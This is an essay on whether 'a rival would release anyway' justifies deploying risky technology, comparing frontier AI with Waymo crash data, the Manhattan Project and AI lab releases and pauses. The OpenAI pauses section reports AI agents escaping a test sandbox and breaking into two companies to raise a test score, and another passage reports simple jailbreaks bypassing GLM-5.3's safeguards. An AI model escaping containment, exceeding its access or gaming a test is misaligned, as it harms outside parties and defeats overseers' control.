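The sizes of these increases are much less certain. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one kind of attack, and the researchers used AI models to simulate experts for the rest. Where the two could be compared, the AI models often predicted less uplift than the human experts did. The human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which trials usually don't measure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Their baseline is also a world with almost no AI, so they estimate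 the risk added by AI in general, not by any one company's release.

Open-weight models raised the question of marginal risk early. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed comparing them with closed models and with existing technology such as web search. They set out six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
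2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that earlier studies had often covered different steps and made different assumptions, which helped explain why researchers disagreed about the danger. Since then, researchers have worked mostly on the fourth step. The trials provide evidence of what AI adds to search, but they mostly feature closed models. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss addressed open models more directly, but measured the models' performance rather than what people could do with them. The UK government's AI Security Institute finds that open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones, though it considers the size of the gap an open question.

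Researchers have studied defence less than attack. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out the help AI gives defenders, and they want future tests to include people actively protecting the systems under attack. Without such tests, a finding that a model makes attackers 20% more successful doesn't establish how many more attacks would succeed once defenders had the same model.

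None of this work estimates what rivals would release if a developer held back. Researchers could give the comparison group the best rival model on the market, which would show what a new model adds for someone who already has that one. But the argument that release is safer also depends on rivals' unreleased models, and on whether rivals would release them sooner, later or not at all. Four frontier models launched during one eight-week trial, so a comparison group given the best rival model in June could have had an outdated one by August. Researchers could have updated the group's tools after each launch, but they still would not have learned which launches would have happened if another company had waited.

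## Crash records of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Part of this problem doesn't arise with driverless cars, because people still drive in the cities where robotaxis operate. Police record those drivers' crashes, so researchers can measure the baseline instead of forecasting it. But the best-known argument for deploying these cars early predates this evidence and came from a model that two RAND researchers published in 2017.

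### RAND's case against waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked whether regulators should allow driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or hold out for cars that were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how they ran 500 possible futures through the model. They varied how fast people switched to driverless cars, how fast those cars improved, how much people drove and how safe ordinary cars became. Two of the futures looked like this:

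| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Years until driverless cars cover 80% of US miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release of driverless cars saved more lives over the long term in every scenario tested, and over the short term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

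Very little of this benefit comes from the cars being 10% safer. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had done all the driving that year, they would have saved about 3,700 of them, and at that rate it would take roughly 300 years to save 1.1 million. The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that driverless cars learn from being on the road, so that wide use makes them much safer much sooner. Kalra did not conclude that regulators should allow the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. A backlash against one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and Kalra thought the right moment was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse had co-founded a company developing driverless vehicles, which RAND disclosed, saying that it had no influence on the work.)

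Neither of RAND's two scenarios happened. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove only 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million such miles in five areas, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo reports about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same places. Selected city streets are an easier test than all American driving, but the record suggests that a company can use a small fleet to make its cars much safer than human drivers, without first selling millions of mediocre ones. RAND's scenarios are also 20 years apart, so they offer little support to a company that wants to skip six months of testing.

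### Building the human benchmark

Comparing reported crashes directly would overstate how often robotaxis crash relative to human drivers. Until 2025, robotaxi operators had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, whereas human drivers report far less. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

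Waymo builds its benchmark in five steps:

1. It chooses outcomes that appear fairly reliably in both sets of records: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death.
2. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
3. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so counting crashes would nearly halve the human rate.
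4. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.
5. It raises the human injury rate on the assumption that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. It makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries.

The company counts its own crashes using the reports required by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its car, because police data would not include an untouched vehicle either.

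In *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did not adjust the human figures. They instead read the operators' descriptions of driverless crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that test, even counting the "maybes". They also used average human rates for whole urban areas, without giving more weight to the districts where robotaxis drive.

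These choices affect some cities far more than others. The table gives human injury crashes per million miles from each source. The middle column shows the IIHS figures divided by 0.68, which is Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| City | IIHS | IIHS, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
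| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the correction accounts for nearly the whole difference. In San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as the IIHS one, probably because IIHS averaged over the suburbs while Waymo concentrated on the dense districts its cars serve. Waymo's adjustment is sensible, since cars that drive mostly downtown shouldn't be compared with a suburban baseline. But it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on how well Waymo has modelled the risk of particular districts. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, and the IIHS figures give about 76%.

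### What the crash counts show

The counts below are calculated from the reductions that Waymo reports for its 271.3 million miles. The ranges are 95% intervals based on those counts. They account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
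| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The benchmark is inexact, and its correction for unreported injuries is a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Removing the correction would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%, so the finding of a large reduction doesn't depend on it. The company also pools results from all its software versions. A statistical example on its page uses an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which gives a reduction of only 71%. The later miles seem to have been safer, though changes in the mix of cities may explain some of the improvement.

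Teoh and colleagues analyzed fewer miles, about 50 million, and found a smaller advantage. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and in 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had just two such crashes there.

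The advantage also varies by type of crash. A peer-reviewed Waymo study in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. On the company's latest figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 against 169, because a careful car can still be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

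*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern by comparing the mix of crash types. This method doesn't use mileage, so it could include operators that don't publish their miles. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Jang also identified a weakness in studies that rely on operators' descriptions of crashes. In 46% of the cases where the federal form named a police agency, the description didn't mention the police and the AI model classified the crash as not reportable. Teoh and colleagues partly avoided this problem by treating every crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, regardless of the description.

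### Average, careful and attentive drivers

All these comparisons use average human driving, which includes driving while drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues call this an important baseline but warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe", because it reflects how people drive, not how well they could. By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, objects in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record.

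The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, and higher than the European rail rule that a new system be at least as safe as the old one. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles, which is a counterfactual test. A car that drove better than the average driver but worse than a careful and competent one could pass the counterfactual test and still fall short of the careful-and-competent standard.

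Nobody has measured the crash rate of careful and competent drivers. Researchers would need to know how many miles they drive, but mileage data don't distinguish them from other drivers. Waymo makes the same point about unimpaired drivers. If careful and competent drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 64%. To match Waymo, they would need 82% fewer than average.

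Waymo's fleet is modern, but the age of the cars explains little of their advantage over human drivers. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

Waymo's engineers use a more demanding baseline in simulation, an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict. In a 2022 study, Waymo researchers used reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes and replaced the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake with either this model driver or the company's software. The model driver avoided 10 crashes and the software avoided 12, so the software had a third fewer collisions, a much smaller advantage than the 82% on real roads. A difference of two crashes could easily be chance, and Waymo designed both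 the software and the test. The simulation and road figures also measure different things, because the simulations leave out crashes that the software avoids by not speeding or running red lights.

### Deaths, unfamiliar crashes and duties of care

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of judging driverless cars by an average crash rate, objects that the cars have driven too few miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths. Human drivers were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles in data from Teoh and colleagues. At that rate, Waymo's cars should have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles studied. They had none, but there was a one-in-three chance of that even if they were exactly as deadly as human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about 6, and a total of two would still be statistically compatible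 with the human rate.

Waymo accepts that it needs more miles, and it doesn't yet report deaths separately. It relies on combined figures for serious injury or death, and on simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The serious-injury record is good indirect evidence about deaths as long as robotaxi crashes are fatal about as often as crashes by human drivers.

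That might not hold if driverless cars crash in ways that people don't. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the driverless car was stationary at impact 65% of the time, against 6% for human-driven cars. The driverless cars may have stopped out of caution, or they may have stopped where other drivers didn't expect them to. Jang reports that *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* found accidents less likely with automation in most situations but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk. That analysis included cars with driver assistance as well as driverless ones, so it is weak evidence about robotaxis alone.

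A good crash record on city streets may not apply to freeways, which Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS study both leave out. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off the state's freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. These incidents are consistent with 82% fewer injury crashes on city streets.

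Koopman is also concerned that a lower total could hide a transfer of risk from people in cars to people outside them. The IIHS study could not rule this out for cyclists. It recorded three Waymo crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate predicts, with an interval from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo's later data are more reassuring. They show 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65, and 7 involving pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93.

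Empty cars complicate this comparison, since nobody inside can be hurt. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 66% of those with human drivers and 28% of those with driverless cars, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with people on board are counted. Empty vehicles therefore explain about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer to the claim that driverless cars' safety advantage is an illusion, though an empty car is no safer for people outside it.

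Koopman's objection about duties of care is harder to answer with data. He and the law professor William Widen have argued that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. A motorist who carelessly hits a child can't use the previous ten years of excellent driving as a defence. In 2026 US investigators opened a case on a Waymo car that had struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The fleet's average is irrelevant to whether that car should have slowed down. Waymo partly agrees, saying that its crash statistics do not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It says it decides this before release through a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable.

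### What a driverless trip replaces

A lower crash rate per mile reduces the number of crashes only if robotaxis take the place of more dangerous driving. Let *d* be the share of Waymo's miles that replace miles an average human would have driven, and suppose the rest are extra traffic. Each million Waymo miles then changes the number of injury crashes by

0.67 − 3.77*d*

which is a reduction only if *d* exceeds about 18%. Waymo argues instead that its service could increase crashes only by raising total traffic by more than 80%, which seems unrealistic. That threshold is wrong as a general rule. If every robotaxi mile were extra, crashes would rise however small the increase in traffic. Still, 18% is a low bar for a taxi service.

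Empty driving somewhat raises the number of crashes per passenger mile. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, 31 involved empty cars, so the cars probably drive a good deal between passengers. If a robotaxi drives half a mile empty for every mile with a passenger, it has about 1.0 injury crashes per million passenger miles. Someone who takes a robotaxi instead of driving at average risk still reduces injury crashes by about 73%. Someone who takes one instead of a bus that would have run anyway adds the full 1.0 injury crashes per million miles. The benefit is greatest when a robotaxi takes home someone who would have driven drunk.

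How often each of these happens is mostly guesswork. Waymo likens its service to human ride-hailing, so many of its passengers might otherwise have taken an Uber, including some who had been drinking. A larger share of its reportable crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark (41% against 27%), which suggests that Waymo drives more at night, when human drivers crash more. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but the Waymo pilot it used covered only about a million driverless miles. Waymo says that public data on taxi and ride-hailing crashes are still too limited for a proper benchmark. Teoh and colleagues want more research on how robotaxi miles relate to ride-hailing miles, because extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit.

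### Why frontier AI has no equivalent record

At the human rate, a fleet would have three or four injury crashes per million miles on average, so a large safety advantage becomes visible within months. An AI developer worried about an engineered pandemic can't wait for several to happen before judging the risk. After a lot of work on definitions, crashes per million miles also mean roughly the same thing for a robotaxi and a person, whereas AI companies have no agreed unit of use over which to count harms. Researchers can also observe human drivers, but no one can observe what would have happened if an AI company had held back its model.

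This advantage disappears when a robotaxi company claims to be safer than a rival, as AI developers do. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes in Cruise's driverless operations and 64 in Waymo's. They could not compare the companies' crash rates per mile because only Waymo had published enough mileage data.

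## Cases that test whether a rival would have gone ahead

The closest evidence of what a developer's rivals would do comes from cases where someone held back or had a good reason to stop. People had usually predicted what a rival would do, and we can partly check those predictions against what the rival later did.

### How AI leaders put the argument

In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Within six years, several of OpenAI's senior staff had left to found Anthropic, on the theory that a careful company at the frontier could reduce the risk from the whole industry. Both companies set out to be safer than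 existing AI developers, but they also added to the competition.

Amodei says his "Race to the Top", the idea that rivals will copy good practice, does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But in the same essay he rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". These two positions predict different behaviour when a leading company holds back. If rivals copy good practice, some of them should hold back too, but if they take every opportunity the company leaves open, they should press on.

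OpenAI instead argues that gradual release is safer than a bigger shock later. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a series of increasingly capable systems gives people and governments time to adapt, which a sudden leap would not. This argument assumes that the capability will arrive anyway. OpenAI states this assumption in its cybersecurity action plan, which says that advanced AI capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly" and are unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long.

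### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, grew out of the fear that Germany would build one first. Physicists who had fled the Nazis began to worry after two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of the danger. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944, had reasoned that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

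The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, but Germany was not close to building one. By mid-1942 its authorities had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and its physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The Allies learned this in late November 1944, when the Alsos intelligence mission seized the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

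The work continued even after James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, told Rotblat that the Germans had given up. Rotblat left on Christmas Eve, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. In an essay forty years later, Rotblat recalled that many colleagues had stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

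Fear of Germany was never everyone's reason for building the atomic bomb. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the Manhattan Project already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge. An argument about a rival is hard to refute when the people making it can switch to another rival. Ending the war with Japan may have been a good reason to continue, but it was a new reason that the original fear of Hitler did not support.

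The Soviet Union did build a bomb and tested it in August 1949. Its first device was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on the design. Soviet physicists would very probably have succeeded without the spies, but later. Nobody knows how hard Stalin would have pushed them if the Americans had stopped in 1944.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs, in February 2019. It withheld the full model because people might use it for spam, impersonation or fake news, and published a much smaller version. It expected that others could reproduce the work, and said a staged release would give researchers and governments time to discuss the risks. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

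The forecast was right. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of the full-sized model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also announced a replica, but decided not to publish it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. The Brown release alone was enough to make the model available. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, so the episode is weak evidence of what holding back a truly dangerous one would achieve.

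Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude by mid-2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, in part because it didn't want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and set off a commercial race anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

A rival did go ahead in this case, but Anthropic may have influenced its decision. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's unreleased model helped start the race the company was trying to avoid. Launching Claude earlier might have started that race four or five months sooner, or it might have attracted little notice because few people had heard of Anthropic.

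### Claude Mythos Preview

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview offers better evidence, because Anthropic made a forecast with dates. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability and limited access to give defenders a head start. About 40 trusted organisations had access by early May. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities.

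OpenAI took about three weeks to roughly match Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute published its tests of GPT-5.5. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

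These scores are too close to show which model was better. They also come from an early version of Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute later found that a newer version did better and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Even so, Anthropic had clearly overestimated its lead. The research group Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, but it based that trend on models that outsiders could see, and OpenAI was already far along with its own model. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reported Altman saying in April that OpenAI was getting "similar results to Anthropic".

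The release of GPT-5.5 supports the premise that a rival would deploy, but not that the rival would be careless. OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version and gave only vetted defenders a more permissive one, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June it made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

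The Chinese company Z.ai, a less careful rival, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released its weights about two weeks later. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for a competitor, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also rated the model highly for cyber ability. CAISI had found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai's previous model, released in June, was similar in cyber ability to a Claude model from February, so a lag of four or five months looks typical for Z.ai.

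| System held back | Comparable system from someone else | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version, February 2019 | Students' replica, August 2019 | 6 months |
| First Claude, mid-2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Roughly 5 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, with safeguards, April 2026 | About 3 weeks |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, downloadable, August 2026 | Under 5 months |

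GLM-5.3 is close to the rival in Anthropic's argument, comparable in one dangerous ability and much less protected. But Anthropic's release of its own models did not keep it off the market. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards. They had therefore been on sale for two months when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

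Z.ai partly copied Anthropic's restraint. Like Anthropic, it first gave access to selected security partners, and it delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that Z.ai was the first Chinese lab they knew of to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying open weights. But a two-week delay is very short, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

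Z.ai also used a version of the "someone worse" argument against Anthropic. Baptista and Chen report its view that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools for defence, instead of a few companies controlling them. If attackers will get these abilities anyway, withholding them from ordinary defenders does harm. A case reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives this argument some support. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an earlier GLM model to investigate a break-in after American models had refused to help.

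It is uncertain whether restricting Mythos reduced harm. Defenders with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, a real benefit even if their head start was shorter than planned. Blanco reports that, according to the analyst Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. But the weights had then been available for less than six weeks, and attackers seldom reveal which model they used. If few such attacks occur, it might be because defenders used their time well or because the model was less dangerous than its test scores suggest.

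Amodei thinks Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June. He also says that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. This counts against the Race to the Top, because it suggests that customers reward looser safeguards as well as careful ones.

### OpenAI's pauses and the petition

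OpenAI slowed down in the summer because of its own accident. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test. On 7 August it concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework.

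On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. A significant number of Astra workloads also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It says the new security work caused "great cost and delays", and it doesn't make any of these steps conditional on what competitors do.

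No rival announced a matching pause in August. Axios described Chinese labs that month as forging ahead while some American ones slowed their releases. But GLM-5.3 came out too soon after OpenAI's pause to have been a response to it, and a company that sped up to take advantage of the pause would have had little reason to say so.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' "Pacing the Frontier" petition, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. One criticism listed by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief is that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop on its own. OpenAI's two-week pause partly supports this criticism, because it shows that one company can slow down alone for a while, though not that it could do so for a year.

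Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. The signatories seem to describe a different game. They want everyone to slow down together, and if their employers agree, each company would slow down once it trusted the others to do the same. One company's visible restraint could then help build that trust. If some companies would keep racing even after all the others had stopped, only enforcement would hold them back. Either kind of company could easily endorse a slowdown, so an endorsement doesn't show whether a company would stop if the others did.

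### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei went further in two essays that autumn. In September he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could, within six to 12 months, become capable of taking over computers across the whole internet. But a slower pace would require coordination, and the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees.

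In November he announced some slowing without it. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

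Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he put their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead and an eighth of a 12-month one. A company with such a lead could therefore delay by six weeks several times before a Chinese rival caught up, though an American rival might overtake it much sooner.

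The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think Anthropic's delay of one training run will have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median effect of two to three days. The group uses a computer model of how AI progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research, and treats its results as medians of wide ranges of possible outcomes. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January can begin from a better position than one started in November.

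The same model gives much more weight to waiting periods that apply again and again:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The first row is for a scenario in which Anthropic keeps its experimental rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The second is for the wait that Amodei wants Congress to require, on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how AI research speeds up. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

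Even if it is right, the delay might be worthwhile. Six weeks of security work could stop a thief from stealing the model, whether or not it postpones anything. Amodei and Lifland could also both be right about the size of the delay, since a product released six weeks late can lose customers even if research slows by only three days. But if research barely slows, the delay is a poor test of whether a company could survive a real pause.

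Lifland disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally about pausing. He reads Amodei as suggesting that a US slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

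Amodei and Lifland both take the Chinese rival seriously. Amodei treats its determination to go ahead as a reason not to pause, whereas Lifland would use a pause to find out how determined it is.

### What a visible pause might change

People who favour a pause by one company argue that the usual prediction, that rivals would go ahead anyway, leaves out how others would react to the pause. If a company gave up billions of dollars in revenue because of alarming results in its own tests, it would be hard to accuse it of hyping its products. Governments and staff at other companies might ask whether those companies had found the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related point that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it as well. If that is true, stopping should relieve some of the pressure on them.

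Events in 2026 give this view some support. Axios credits Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos with pushing the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper, and the White House reportedly urged the company not to widen access to the model. OpenAI's disclosure of its runaway agents helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, even though OpenAI is a competitor. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

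In both cases a company had published specific, alarming evidence. A pause with only a vague statement about safety might confuse governments more than it persuaded them to act, and investors might suspect a hidden commercial problem. The evidence could also help competitors if it revealed how to build the capability that caused the alarm. And a company that stopped for long would lose income that pays for its safety research. Anthropic's delay is a weak test of these points, because Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it. The day before he announced it, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. By early December it was too soon to know whether any rival would follow Anthropic's lead.

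### What the cases cannot settle

OpenAI must have been close already when Mythos Preview came out, since it released GPT-5.5 three weeks later and nobody trains a frontier model in three weeks. But the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI would have loosened its guardrails to compete if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April. Similarly, Z.ai may have delayed for two weeks because it was imitating Anthropic, because governments pressured it, or because its own tests took that long.

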